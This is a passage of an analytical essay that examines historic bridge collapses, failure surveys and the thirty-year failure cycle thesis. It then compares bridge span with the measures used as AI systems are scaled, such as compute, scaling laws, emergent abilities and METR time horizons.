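| Unknown | 10% |

This does not quite answer the question of missing theory, because the 26 per cent in the top row can include both effects that a designer forgot and effects that nobody knew about. The 22 per cent who accepted the risk knew about it and had not forgotten it. Cooper belongs with them, at least for the extra weight at Quebec, since he learned of it and let the work go on.

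Frühwald and colleagues also reprint a survey by Walker, probably the same Walker who worked with Sibly. He judged that a larger factor of safety would have prevented only 10 per cent of the failures, and attributed the other 90 per cent to gross human errors that checking and supervision could reduce. The most common cause, at 36 per cent, was a poor understanding of the loads or of how the structure behaved, and all four bridges could fit that category.

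Larger safety factors could have prevented some of these collapses, although Walker thought they could not guard against such misunderstandings. Limiting loads to one-sixth of the breaking load would have ruled out the Dee girders, and much lower stresses would probably have saved the Quebec chords. Walker's view fits Tacoma better, because extra strength against a steady push would not necessarily have stopped the deck from twisting.

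The largest of these collections devoted to bridges is Scheer's *Failed Bridges* (2010). Scheer, a German professor of structural engineering who had often served as an expert witness, gathered 536 failures from journals, official files, newspapers and his own cases, and had detailed information on 440 of them.

| Type of failure | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In service, without outside action | 142 | 26% |
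| During construction | 125 | 23% |
| Collapse of falsework (temporary supports) | 74 | 14% |
| Ship collision | 64 | 12% |
| Flood, ice, floating timber or hurricane | 54 | 10% |
| Impact from traffic on or under the bridge | 45 | 8% |
| Fire or explosion | 26 | 5% |
| Earthquake | 6 | 1% |

These groups describe the circumstances of a failure more than its cause. Scheer listed the Tay Bridge among failures without outside action, even though it fell in a gale. When he assigned causes, he preferred to name what people did rather than the technical result. If a site crew overloaded a bridge because nobody had told them its limit, he recorded a lack of information rather than an overload. He warned that many failures had several causes and that his data were not representative enough for statistics.

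Scheer concluded that inaccurate structural analysis caused none of the collapses in his book. He mainly blamed bad workmanship and the failure to think through how an accident might happen. D. W. Smith's earlier survey of 143 bridge failures, which Scheer summarises, attributed only one to inaccurate analysis and almost half to floods. Yet among the 295 cases in which Matousek and Schneider found a planning or design error, 34 per cent involved structural analysis. This difference may arise partly because engineers calculate bridges more carefully than ordinary buildings, but the surveys also classify errors differently. One survey could count a correct calculation that leaves out the decisive load as an analysis error, while another could count it as a failure to foresee the accident.

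More recent Dutch figures show how strongly the choice of cases affects the result. Terwel, Boot and Nelisse, in *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases*, compared three collections with 741 cases in all, most of them since 1990:

| Source of cases | Number | Main cause in design | Main cause in construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles in a building-industry newspaper | 401 | 15% | 30% |
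| Voluntary, confidential reports | 189 | 61% | 31% |
| Arbitration awards | 151 | 26% | 30% |

More than 80 per cent of the voluntary reports came from local building-control officers and structural engineers, who often find errors on paper before construction. In 84 per cent of those reports, no damage had occurred. Newspapers mostly cover collapses. All three sources cover the same industry in the same country, but the share of failures that began in design differs between them by a factor of four.

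### What the counts can say about record-breaking bridges

The surveys are good evidence that most failures have ordinary causes. Errors in design and construction cause damage at broadly similar rates, and ships, floods and weak scaffolding destroy many bridges that set no records. Scheer calls Petroski's idea that success leads to failure too far-fetched, because the causes are so often banal. But he accepts that changes in size or slenderness have sometimes turned a secondary influence into a major one, and that engineers often have to extrapolate.

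The counts are much weaker evidence of the risk of a record-breaking design. Half of Matousek and Schneider's cases cost less than 20,000 Swiss francs to put right, and about 85 per cent of the Dutch cases are buildings. Scheer discusses all four of the famous bridges, but they make up less than 1 per cent of his collection. A rare type of structure can account for few failures and still be very dangerous. Suppose that 4 of 40 record-breaking bridges had collapsed, along with 532 of a million ordinary ones. The record-breakers would account for under 1 per cent of the collapses, but their failure rate would be nearly 190 times higher. These totals are invented because none of the surveys counts the ambitious bridges that stood.

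The popular claim that human error causes most structural failures depends heavily on what counts as an error. *Human and Organizational Factors Influencing Structural Safety* (Ren, 2024) reports estimates from 60 to 90 per cent and collects about a dozen definitions of error. One, by the engineers Stewart and Melchers, is a departure from "commonly accepted competent professional practice", and Moisseiff made no error by that standard. The psychologist James Reason defines error to include any planned activity that fails to achieve its purpose for reasons other than chance, so Moisseiff did make an error by his definition.

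### Cost, deference and independent checks

Studies of accidents in hospitals and nuclear power plants have mostly attributed them to flawed decisions, bad communication, and poor teamwork or leadership. STRUCTURE magazine (2014) argues that structural engineering could also benefit from examining failures this way, and the four bridges offer many examples. Bouch chose cheaper ties, Moisseiff promised to save $4 million, and the drawing office for the Quebec Bridge was too busy to add up the weights. Canadian officials deferred to Cooper, and Condron deferred to Moisseiff.

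A change of plan can also do harm. In a 1985 study of 147 failures, which Scheer reports, F. C. Hadipriono warned that important information may get lost when a project changes its design concept or the people responsible for it. Quebec's main span grew by 200 feet after the first plans, and at Tacoma one designer's deck was built on piers designed by another.

Terwel (2014), in *Structural Safety*, names the pursuit of the lowest price and short schedules as threats to safety in the Dutch building industry. He also asked industry respondents to compare a successful project with a less successful one. The factors that best distinguished the two included communication, risk management, control and a clear allocation of responsibilities. But the respondents already knew which project had gone badly, which may have influenced their answers. Cost pressure is also too common to explain by itself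 why some bridges fell and others didn't. The Forth Bridge's backers reportedly chose the cheapest design too.

In an independent check, an engineer outside the design team examines the work and has the authority to reject it. Scheer argues for keeping supervisory engineers because two engineers have more information than one, provided both are experienced and dedicated. All four bridges had some outside review, but none had a strong check. Condron lacked the confidence to insist, Hutchinson tested the Tay in fine weather, and nobody checked the stresses Cooper himself had set. American Scientist cites Sutherland's view that the government inspector at the Dee virtually admitted approving the bridge because so many similar ones seemed to be successful. His approval therefore rested on the same extrapolation as Stephenson's design.

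The main objection to the organisational explanation is that even a good checker can't look for an effect that nobody has conceived. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let s be the share of dangerous flaws that nobody in the profession would recognise, m the chance that one person misses a recognisable flaw, and n the number of people who examine the design, including its author. The share of flaws that escapes everyone is

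s + (1 − s) × mⁿ.

With s at 5 per cent and m at 10 per cent, a designer working alone misses 14.5 per cent of the flaws. One checker reduces this to 6 per cent and a second to 5.1 per cent, but adding more checkers cannot bring it below 5 per cent. Real checkers miss more flaws than the formula predicts, because they have similar training and tend to miss the same things.

The objection is sound for the twisting at Tacoma, but not for the weight of the Quebec steel or the wind load on the Tay towers, which a checker could have calculated. It also assumes that a checker only looks for known errors. A checker can also ask how far a design departs from the earlier bridges used to justify it, and demand a test or a more cautious design if it departs far.

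At Tacoma, Condron's wider deck might not have been enough. If the twisting frequency had stayed the same, the critical wind speed by Larsen's formula would have been about 28 mph, well below the 42 mph wind on the morning of the collapse. But a reviewer who insisted on keeping Eldridge's deep trusses would probably have saved the bridge without knowing anything about flutter.

A reviewer who cautiously vetoed every large departure from experience would also have stopped the successful Forth Bridge, whose main spans were far longer than those of any earlier cantilever bridge.

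### How clear the warning signs were

Brady reports that Sibly and Walker found unheeded warnings before all of these collapses. But warnings are easy to pick out once the outcome is known, and Scheer admits that it is generally easy to see after a collapse how it could have been prevented. Ren cites researchers who regard "human error" as a label applied in hindsight, and criticises failure investigations that stop at that label without asking why a decision made sense at the time.

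People are also more likely to record warning signs after a bridge falls. Because the Tay Bridge fell, an inquiry heard from painters who had tied down their paint pots while working on it. Nobody seems to have collected such stories from painters on bridges that stood. At least five new suspension bridges moved visibly in the wind between 1938 and 1940. Only the Tacoma Narrows fell, although engineers had added stays or ties to several of the others.

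How much a sign should worry an engineer depends on how often sound bridges show it too. The chance that a bridge with the sign is really in danger is

r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f),

where r is the share of all bridges that are in danger, d the chance that an endangered bridge shows the sign, and f the chance that a sound one does. If r is 1 per cent, d is 90 per cent and f is 10 per cent, the result is about 8 per cent. An engineer who dismissed the sign would be right eleven times out of twelve, and the twelfth time he would look reckless. But a one-in-twelve chance of collapse is still ample reason to close a bridge and measure it, so hindsight excuses a wrong diagnosis more readily than a failure to investigate.

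The warning signs were clearer at some of the four bridges than at others. Stephenson apparently never heard of the deflections that the painters measured at the Dee, so he can hardly have ignored them. Noble regarded the chattering ties at the Tay as a maintenance problem. At Quebec the danger was plain enough that the foreman and Cooper each moved to halt the work before the collapse. The engineers at Tacoma took the vertical waves seriously enough to test models in a wind tunnel, but twisting, a largely different motion, destroyed the deck.

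## How well the extrapolation account fits the wider record of bridges

The surveys show that most bridge failures have ordinary causes. This doesn't contradict Sibly and Walker, who studied only accidents in which engineers carried an established method into a new situation. Their account could still be wrong about those accidents. Henry Petroski later applied it to more cases than they did.

### The argument and the thirty-year interval

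According to Brady, Sibly and Walker examined 143 accidents. D. W. Smith's survey covered the same number of failures, so they may have used his collection. They picked out a few cases in which a well-established form of bridge had suddenly failed, and argued that these followed a common course:

1. In the early bridges of a form, some factor has little effect on strength or stability, sometimes because designers guard against it.
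2. The form succeeds, and over the years engineers forget why the design method works and where it stops being valid.
3. Designers make the bridges larger or lighter, and the neglected factor becomes important.
4. Warning signs appear, often on other bridges of the same form, and designers do not act on them.
5. A designer, "perhaps a little complacent", extends the method once too often.

Suspension bridges fit this description best, since designers abandoned Roebling's defences against wind after decades of success.

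The Dee, Tay, Quebec and Tacoma collapses and the box-girder collapses of 1970 came 32, 28, 33 and 30 years apart. Sibly and Walker offered the roughly thirty-year interval as "a point for discussion" and accepted that it might be a coincidence. They suggested that it might be long enough for knowledge to be lost between one generation of engineers and the next.

That explanation fits several of the bridges badly. Stephenson himself had put up the first girder of the Dee type only eight years before the collapse. Bouch designed the towers of both the Belah and Tay bridges. Moisseiff applied deflection theory to the Manhattan Bridge in 1909 and was still using it at Tacoma, although the knowledge he neglected was Roebling's, which did come from an earlier generation. In American Scientist, Petroski compared the cycle with the work of the literary scholar Franco Moretti, who found that types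 of novel also rise and fall over about thirty years. Petroski conceded that nobody had a good explanation for the regularity in either field.

### Box girders and footbridges

Sibly's doctoral thesis ended with a short discussion of the Milford Haven Bridge in Wales, also called the Cleddau Bridge. It collapsed during construction in 1970 and killed four people. A few months later the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne also collapsed during construction and killed 35. Both bridges were built from steel box girders, which are hollow beams of thin plates welded together.

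A thin plate squeezed from its ends can buckle outwards, like a sheet of card. For a long plate held along both sides, the stress at which this happens is about

3.6 × E × (t / b)²,

where E is the stiffness of the steel, t the thickness of the plate and b its width between supports. A plate 50 times as wide as it is thick buckles at about 300 newtons per square millimetre. Ordinary bridge steel yields at about 250, so a designer can ignore buckling. If the plate is 100 times as wide as it is thick, the figure falls to 74.

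Welding reduces the margin further. A weld shrinks as it cools, stretching the metal beside it and squeezing the rest of the plate. If it leaves a tenth of the plate's width stretched at 250 newtons per square millimetre, the other nine-tenths must be squeezed at about 28 before the bridge carries any load. Plates are also never perfectly flat. Brady attributes the box-girder collapses to these stresses and imperfections of shape, which matter much less in thick plates.

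The new behaviour fits Sibly and Walker's pattern, but the history fits it less well. Firth's *Learning from history* describes box girders as a relatively new technology that had developed rapidly in the 1960s, so engineers had hardly had time to forget the basis of the design. The British government's committee of inquiry, under Sir Alec Merrison, wrote new technical rules, but it also wanted independent checks of the design and the method of erection, a clear division of responsibility, and enough qualified supervisors on site. The committee evidently thought that poor organisation was a cause as well as missing theory.

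For the year 2000, Petroski chose the London Millennium Bridge, which did not collapse. This very shallow suspension bridge for pedestrians opened in June 2000 and swayed so much that its operators closed it three days later. It reopened in February 2002. The Passerelle Solferino, an arched footbridge in Paris, had closed on its opening day in 1999 because it also swayed.

Designers had treated a crowd as a vertical load, but walkers also push sideways, to the left with one foot and to the right with the other. At two steps a second, they complete one sideways cycle each second, and both footbridges swayed naturally at close to that rate. According to American Scientist, once the deck moved, people adjusted their steps to keep their balance, and this made the deck move more. As in torsional flutter, the motion helped create the forces that increased it.

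A simple model shows why a test could miss this. If friction supplies damping b, and each walker takes away a small amount c, the damping that remains with n walkers is

b − n × c.

The sway dies away if n is below b / c and grows if n is above it. Before the Solferino bridge opened, engineers had 150 people dance on it to a beat chosen to expose such problems. If the limit was, say, 160 walkers, the test could have looked reassuring even though a slightly larger crowd would make the bridge sway.

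Crowds had already made the Auckland Harbour Bridge sway in 1975 and the Golden Gate in 1987, but footbridge designers generally regarded these warning signs as oddities of road bridges. The footbridges therefore match Sibly and Walker's description of the technical cause. However, one was an arch and the other a suspension bridge, so Petroski had to group them by a shared design assumption instead of by their form.

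### What counts as a failure

In 1993 Petroski forecast that the next major failure would be of a cable-stayed bridge, around 2000. The Millennium Bridge did not match that forecast. The forecast was known widely enough that the Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters* reported it to readers in Alaska, where Sitka has a cable-stayed bridge.

A cable-stayed bridge hangs its deck from straight cables that run directly to the towers. In a 2006 article for AISC, the American steel construction institute, Petroski noted that engineers had intended the form for spans of up to 1,200 feet, but by the 1990s were building spans of nearly 3,000. Cables had begun to vibrate in the wind, often when it was raining. On China's Dong Ting Lake Bridge, cables 10 inches thick moved sideways by as much as 4 feet until engineers fitted dampers. These developments resembled those on suspension bridges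 before the Tacoma Narrows collapse, but no cable-stayed bridge collapsed when the pattern predicted. Petroski then wrote that the closure of the Millennium Bridge "could be interpreted as a major bridge failure", and predicted the next major failure for about 2030.

Petroski was less consistent about the Minneapolis bridge, which carried Interstate 35W over the Mississippi and collapsed in 2007, killing 13 people. When asked soon afterwards whether this was the disaster he had predicted, he said that 2007 "might still be in the range" (Discover, *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of*). According to Brady, Petroski's 2012 book excluded the collapse because it was caused by undersized gusset plates, which join the bars of a truss, and not by a new type of behaviour. But Petroski (2016), in *“Good Enough” Bridges Aren’t Good Enough*, named it alongside Tacoma as an example of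 the cycle.

If an event seven years late counts, one seven years early presumably does too. Each thirty-year cycle would then have a fifteen-year window, so half of all years would qualify. The window for 2030 runs from 2023 to 2037 and already includes the collapse of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge, which a ship struck in 2024. A useful forecast would have to specify the type of bridge, the behaviour and the period in advance. Petroski named the type and an approximate date, and his first forecast failed.

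The extrapolation account fits the record even less well when closures are counted as well as collapses. Fish (2025), in *Bridge Failures and Lessons Learnt*, reserves "collapse" for a sudden, total loss, and uses "failure" for anything from a worn expansion joint to an urgent closure. By that definition the Millennium Bridge failed, but so did many other bridges in years that don't fit the cycle. Fish lists eight causes of failure, one of which is overstretching engineering understanding. The others include poor maintenance and unexpected defects in materials.

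### How easily an even spacing arises

At first sight the intervals look too regular to be chance. If three collapses fell at random between 1847 and 1970, the odds that all four gaps would lie between 28 and 33 years are about 1 in 4,000. But that assumes nobody selected the collapses. If an author can pick any three from n candidates, the expected number of equally regular series is

n × (n − 1) × (n − 2) / 6 × 1 / 4,000.

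With 10 candidates this is 0.03, so a regular series would be surprising. With 30 it is about one, and with 50 nearly five.

Other lists of famous collapses contain plenty of alternatives to those in the well-known thirty-year series. Åkesson, a former lecturer at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, chose 20 collapses for a textbook. From his list, the Ashtabula Bridge (1876) could replace the Tay, and either the Hasselt (1938) or the Sandö (1939) bridge could replace Tacoma. The list therefore contains six series at least as regular as the well-known one. It also includes five collapses between 1957 and 1969, and counting them would eliminate the thirty-year gap before 1970. One of his three cases from 1970 is the Britannia Bridge in Wales, which a fire wrecked.

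Sibly and Walker chose collapses with a particular kind of cause, without regard to their dates, which makes the regularity more impressive than if they had searched for it. But there are only five events, and the first date predicted from them passed without the kind of collapse Petroski expected. The case for a thirty-year cycle is therefore weak, though the argument about secondary factors does not depend on there being a cycle.

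### What the designers extrapolated

If longer spans were the danger, the bridges that went furthest beyond earlier spans should have failed most often. The table compares each main span with the longest earlier one of the same form. It compares the Forth with the 148-foot railway cantilever that *Engineering* identified.

| Bridge | Span compared with longest predecessor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
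| Dee, 1847 | 11% longer | Fell |
| Tay, 1879 | No record | Fell |
| Forth, 1890 | More than 11 times as long | Stands |
| Quebec, 1907 | 5% longer | Fell |
| Second Quebec, 1917 | 5% longer than the Forth | Stands |
| George Washington, 1931 | 89% longer | Stands |
| Golden Gate, 1937 | 20% longer | Stands, with bracing added later |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | 33% shorter | Fell |

The three largest increases in span succeeded. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which collapsed, had only the third-longest span in the world. These eight bridges are too few and too famous to support a general rule, but they rule out a simple link between record spans and collapse.

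Other quantities had changed more than length. Tacoma's deck was much lighter than the Golden Gate's and narrower for its span. At Quebec, Cooper's stress limit for extreme loads was 43 per cent above the highest stress in Baker's table for the Forth, although Cooper's steel was weaker. The Tay's towers were lighter than the brick piers Bouch had first planned, and he allowed for less wind than in his earlier designs. Of the four bridges, only the Dee could plausibly have collapsed mainly because of its length.

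Even at the Dee bridge, the last increase in span was only 11 per cent. With the same cross-section, that increase would reduce the margin against sideways buckling by about a quarter. But Stephenson had started at 60 feet, and over the whole series the margin would have fallen by more than three-quarters. Comparing a bridge only with the one before it hides this gradual change, so it is better to compare it with the evidence that first justified the method. The evidence for the Dee's strength formula came from beams less than a twentieth as long as the bridge's girders.

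LABC's *Lighter, bigger, taller, longer* reports that Britain's Standing Committee on Structural Safety similarly counts a structure as large if its dimensions bring in effects that engineers do not understand well, or if "secondary effects pose challenges". By that definition, Tacoma was a large bridge in 1940, but the George Washington Bridge, whose span was 700 feet longer, arguably was not, because its weight kept the effects of wind minor.

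This narrower version of the account fits the four collapses much better, but it is harder to disprove, because after almost any collapse an investigator can find some quantity that lay outside the tested range. A fair test would cover every long bridge of a given period, including those that stood. Researchers who did not know which bridges had failed would record how far each one departed from earlier practice in span, weight, slenderness and stresses. Sibly thought that predicting failures would require a considerable effort of this sort.

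### Why some large steps succeeded

Petroski told Discover that failures tend to happen to standard structures, because engineers take more care over something new. The Forth Bridge fits this pattern, as does James Eads's bridge at St Louis, whose daring arches used steel when it was still a new material. Petroski says the St Louis bridge cost at least twice as much as a merely adequate one would have. It was still in use at its 140th anniversary in 2014.

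The first Quebec Bridge is a strong counterexample to the idea that novelty guarantees care, though novelty may encourage it. Everyone involved knew that the span would be a record, yet nobody tested a model of the chords or added up the weight of the steel in time.

The George Washington Bridge is harder to classify. Its span nearly doubled the record, and Brady notes that it was about as shallow for its length as the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, though far heavier and wider. Ammann had good reason to expect the weight to stiffen the cables against traffic. But engineers in 1931 had no method for calculating flutter, so the bridge's protection against twisting in the wind was partly luck.

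That kind of success can mislead the next designer. Petroski told *Discover* that if the *Titanic* had missed the iceberg, people would have praised its design and other companies would have built even bigger liners. The steadiness of the George Washington Bridge could mislead the designers of lighter bridges in the same way.

### A 3,300-metre span at Messina

Italy is planning a much larger step at the Strait of Messina, between Sicily and the mainland. The bridge's suspended span would be 3,300 metres long, 63 per cent longer than the current record of 2,023 metres, held by Turkey's Çanakkale Bridge, according to Philenews' *Πράσινο φως για τη γέφυρα-μαμούθ της Μεσογείου*. The bridge would carry six lanes of traffic and two railway tracks. Realtid's *Världens längsta bro* says that the towers would be 399 metres high and the deck 60 metres wide, and that the bridge should withstand winds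 of 60 metres a second (134 mph).

The span would be 55 times the width, between the Golden Gate's 47 and Tacoma's 72. The formulas used for Tacoma show that an enlarged copy of its deck would be hopeless here. If the cables sagged by a twelfth of the span, the deck would twist at only about 0.1 cycles a second. By Larsen's formula, a deck with solid edge girders would then begin to flutter at about

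4 × 0.096 × 60 = 23 metres a second,

well under half the design wind. Deeper trusses would do little, because their contribution to stiffness falls with the fourth power of the span. The designers therefore depend on the shape of the deck, which they have divided into three separate steel boxes with gaps between them to let air through.

Engineers justify such a shape with the wind-tunnel tests and calculations developed after the Tacoma collapse. At 1:100, the scale used for the Akashi Kaikyo Bridge, a model of the complete Messina bridge would have a main span of 33 metres. A smaller model would fit in more tunnels, but its results would depend more heavily on Scanlan's "mostly unverified" assumption that the flow stays the same at every scale. Still, the Messina engineers can test for the effect that destroyed the Tacoma bridge before they build, which Moisseiff did not do.

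Earthquakes are a separate difficulty. A magnitude 7.1 earthquake killed nearly 100,000 people around the strait in 1908, and Realtid says the designers have allowed for another of that size. Engineers can run shaking tests only on models and parts of a bridge, not on the finished structure.

The project has also gone through several official reviews:

- In October 2025 Italy's Court of Auditors, which examines public spending, rejected the plan, then priced at €13.5 billion. Deputy prime minister Matteo Salvini called the ruling political.
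- In December the government chose to correct the faults the court had found, which meant starting again almost from the beginning, according to Il Post's *Il progetto del ponte sullo Stretto è tornato indietro di otto mesi* (2025).
- Parliament later approved a cost of €14.442 billion by 160 votes to 110.
- On 4 August 2026 the European Commission cleared up questions about the contract. The cabinet also approved a resolution on overriding public interest, which European law can require for projects that damage protected habitats, as Calabrò (2026), in *Ponte sullo Stretto, svolta decisiva*, reports.
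- By 7 October the state's public works council had unanimously given a favourable opinion. According to Calabrò (2026), in *Ponte sullo Stretto, Ciucci a StrettoWeb*, the next steps are a decision by CIPESS, the ministerial committee for public investment, expected by the end of the month, and then another examination by the Court of Auditors.

The dispute has been largely about cost, procedure, environmental damage and the danger that the mafia will profit from the contracts. A vote in Parliament or a ruling on public spending is little evidence that the bridge will resist flutter. The public works council's opinion is closer to the independent check that Merrison recommended, if its engineers examined the calculations and wind-tunnel results themselves and were free to reject the design.

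The figure of 63 per cent also understates the extrapolation for rail, because the Çanakkale Bridge carries only road traffic. The Messina span would be about 2.4 times as long as the 1,377-metre span of the Tsing Ma Bridge in Hong Kong, one of the longest suspension spans that trains now use.

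## What corresponds to bridge span when AI systems are scaled up

The Messina engineers know that their span is 63 per cent longer than the record, because everyone measures a span in the same way. AI developers also build systems that go beyond earlier ones, but several quantities grow from one system to the next, and it isn't obvious which of them to compare with span. A good counterpart must meet three requirements:

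- People can measure it before anything goes wrong.
- It is growing, so new systems keep leaving the tested range.
- Its growth changes which dangers matter most, as extra length makes a column buckle before it crushes.

It need not be a plain size. At Tacoma, what mattered was how light and narrow the deck was for its length.

### Training, compute and loss

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its developers first train it to predict text. A program compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) with the token that actually follows. The loss is the average of

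−ln(p),

where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. If p was 0.5, the loss for that token is 0.69, and if p was 0.01, it is 4.6. The program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many times. Developers then use examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely.

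Scaling a model means using more parameters, more text or more compute, the total number of arithmetic operations. Training on text takes about

C = 6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Compute is certainly growing. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which the research institute updated in November 2026, developers have increased the training compute of leading language models about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all.

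Loss falls predictably as compute rises. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28.

A model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens would have a loss of 2.58. Multiplying both numbers by 100 takes 10,000 times the compute and lowers the loss to 1.91. Other researchers later refitted the formula's constants but kept its form. In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI says it accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. By comparison, Hodgkinson's formula for iron beams became unreliable when extended to beams about twenty times as long.

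But loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose some behaviour affects one token in a million, and as the model learns it, the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0.1. The average loss falls by only about 0.000005, too little to notice. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success on some programming problems, but the trend reversed on a test that asked models to judge a bet by its odds instead of its outcome. Larger models had been doing worse on that test, and GPT-4 did much better. Loss is like the dead load of a bridge, which engineers can calculate well, whereas a particular behaviour is more like the buckling of one chord.

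Compute also doesn't capture some of the progress in capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic, the developer of Claude, for 11 weeks. In November 2026 it reported that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. The cause is disputed. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites two economists who think that increased spending and other inputs explain much of it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, credits many recent gains to tools around the model, such as programs that run and check its code.

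Outsiders can't always measure compute either. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's year-old Grok 4 as the model with the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Other companies had released much more capable models by then, so they had probably used more compute without publishing the figures.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

If abilities appear without warning as models grow, size is a poor guide to what a new model can do. Jason Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities do appear this way. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost no sums right in a test with two- and three-digit numbers, but a 13-billion-parameter version did much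 better.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring produced most such jumps. If an answer has k steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^k. For ten steps:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
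|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

A steady improvement in the left column can look like a sudden jump in the right column. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its scores looked like they rose smoothly with model size. In a large public collection of tests, two all-or-nothing scoring methods accounted for more than 92 per cent of the apparent jumps.

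This explains many of the published jumps but not all. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that on some tests models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small models repeatedly from different random starting points, and only some runs acquired a given ability. Because of this chance variation, a researcher who trains one model of each size can mistake a gradual rise in the share of successful runs for a jump.

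A curve that looks smooth in hindsight may still have been hard to predict. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reported in 2025 that performance on particular tasks followed a predictable trend in only 39 per cent of the cases they examined.

Buckling helps to reconcile the two positions. Under a load of 95 tonnes, the column in the first section would stand at twice its original length and collapse at three times. An engineer who plotted the buckling load could predict the collapse, while one who recorded only whether each column stood would see a sudden change. But an engineer must already have thought of buckling to plot the buckling load. So Schaeffer and his colleagues can be right about the graphs even if developers are still surprised by an ability they did not think to measure.

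### Capability indexes and time horizons

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score per model. Globaia, a site that charts the index, explains that the method also estimates the difficulty of each test from models that took several of them. The expected result of a model on a test is roughly

1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the difficulty of the test and a a number that reflects how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores mean anything.

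In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the best score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The trend has been 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. These models work through long intermediate steps before answering. Models without such reasoning had gained 6 points a year.

The 90 per cent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to about five and a half months of progress at the current rate. A deeper problem is that nobody knows whether equal numbers of points are equal improvements. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale like Celsius, on which one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. Without such a scale, the claim that progress has sped up depends partly on the choice of scale, as the supposed jumps in ability did.

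The time horizon has a more familiar unit. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which starts by timing skilled contractors on software tasks and then fits a curve to each model's results. The curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where t is the human time for a task, h the 50 per cent horizon and b the steepness of the curve. A horizon is not a firm limit. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, and always failed on another third.

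*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since been faster. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is seven and a half doublings in 35 months, or one every four to five months.

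The newest values are the least certain. Lee notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of its upper limit. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it added a warning: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite" (METR). The commissioners at Quebec had a similar problem, because the testing machine was too small to test the columns that mattered.

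On 20 November, METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

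The trend is more reliable than any single value. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Increasing the horizon by the same factor may not always be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

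Another objection, from Marcus, is that 50 per cent success is a low bar, and by the standards of bridges it is. Naam puts the 80 per cent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours. If its 50 per cent horizon was 16 hours, b in the formula above is 1, and the model would reach 99 per cent success only on tasks of about 10 minutes. That figure is an extrapolation well beyond the data, since METR would need many more very short tasks to measure it.

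Naam himself objects that real work is messier than the tests. From data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal research, he calculates 80 per cent horizons of about 16 and 9 minutes. Estimates from test scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an experienced employee would finish sooner. Even so, the gap is a reason not to treat success on tidy tasks as proof that a system will succeed at messier work.

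### Reinforcement learning, agents and access

A model's index score or time horizon can rise while the balance of its abilities changes. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply to choosing a research direction. A model trained with more reinforcement learning therefore does not improve evenly on its predecessor, much as Tacoma's deck differed from the Golden Gate's in its proportions as well as its size.

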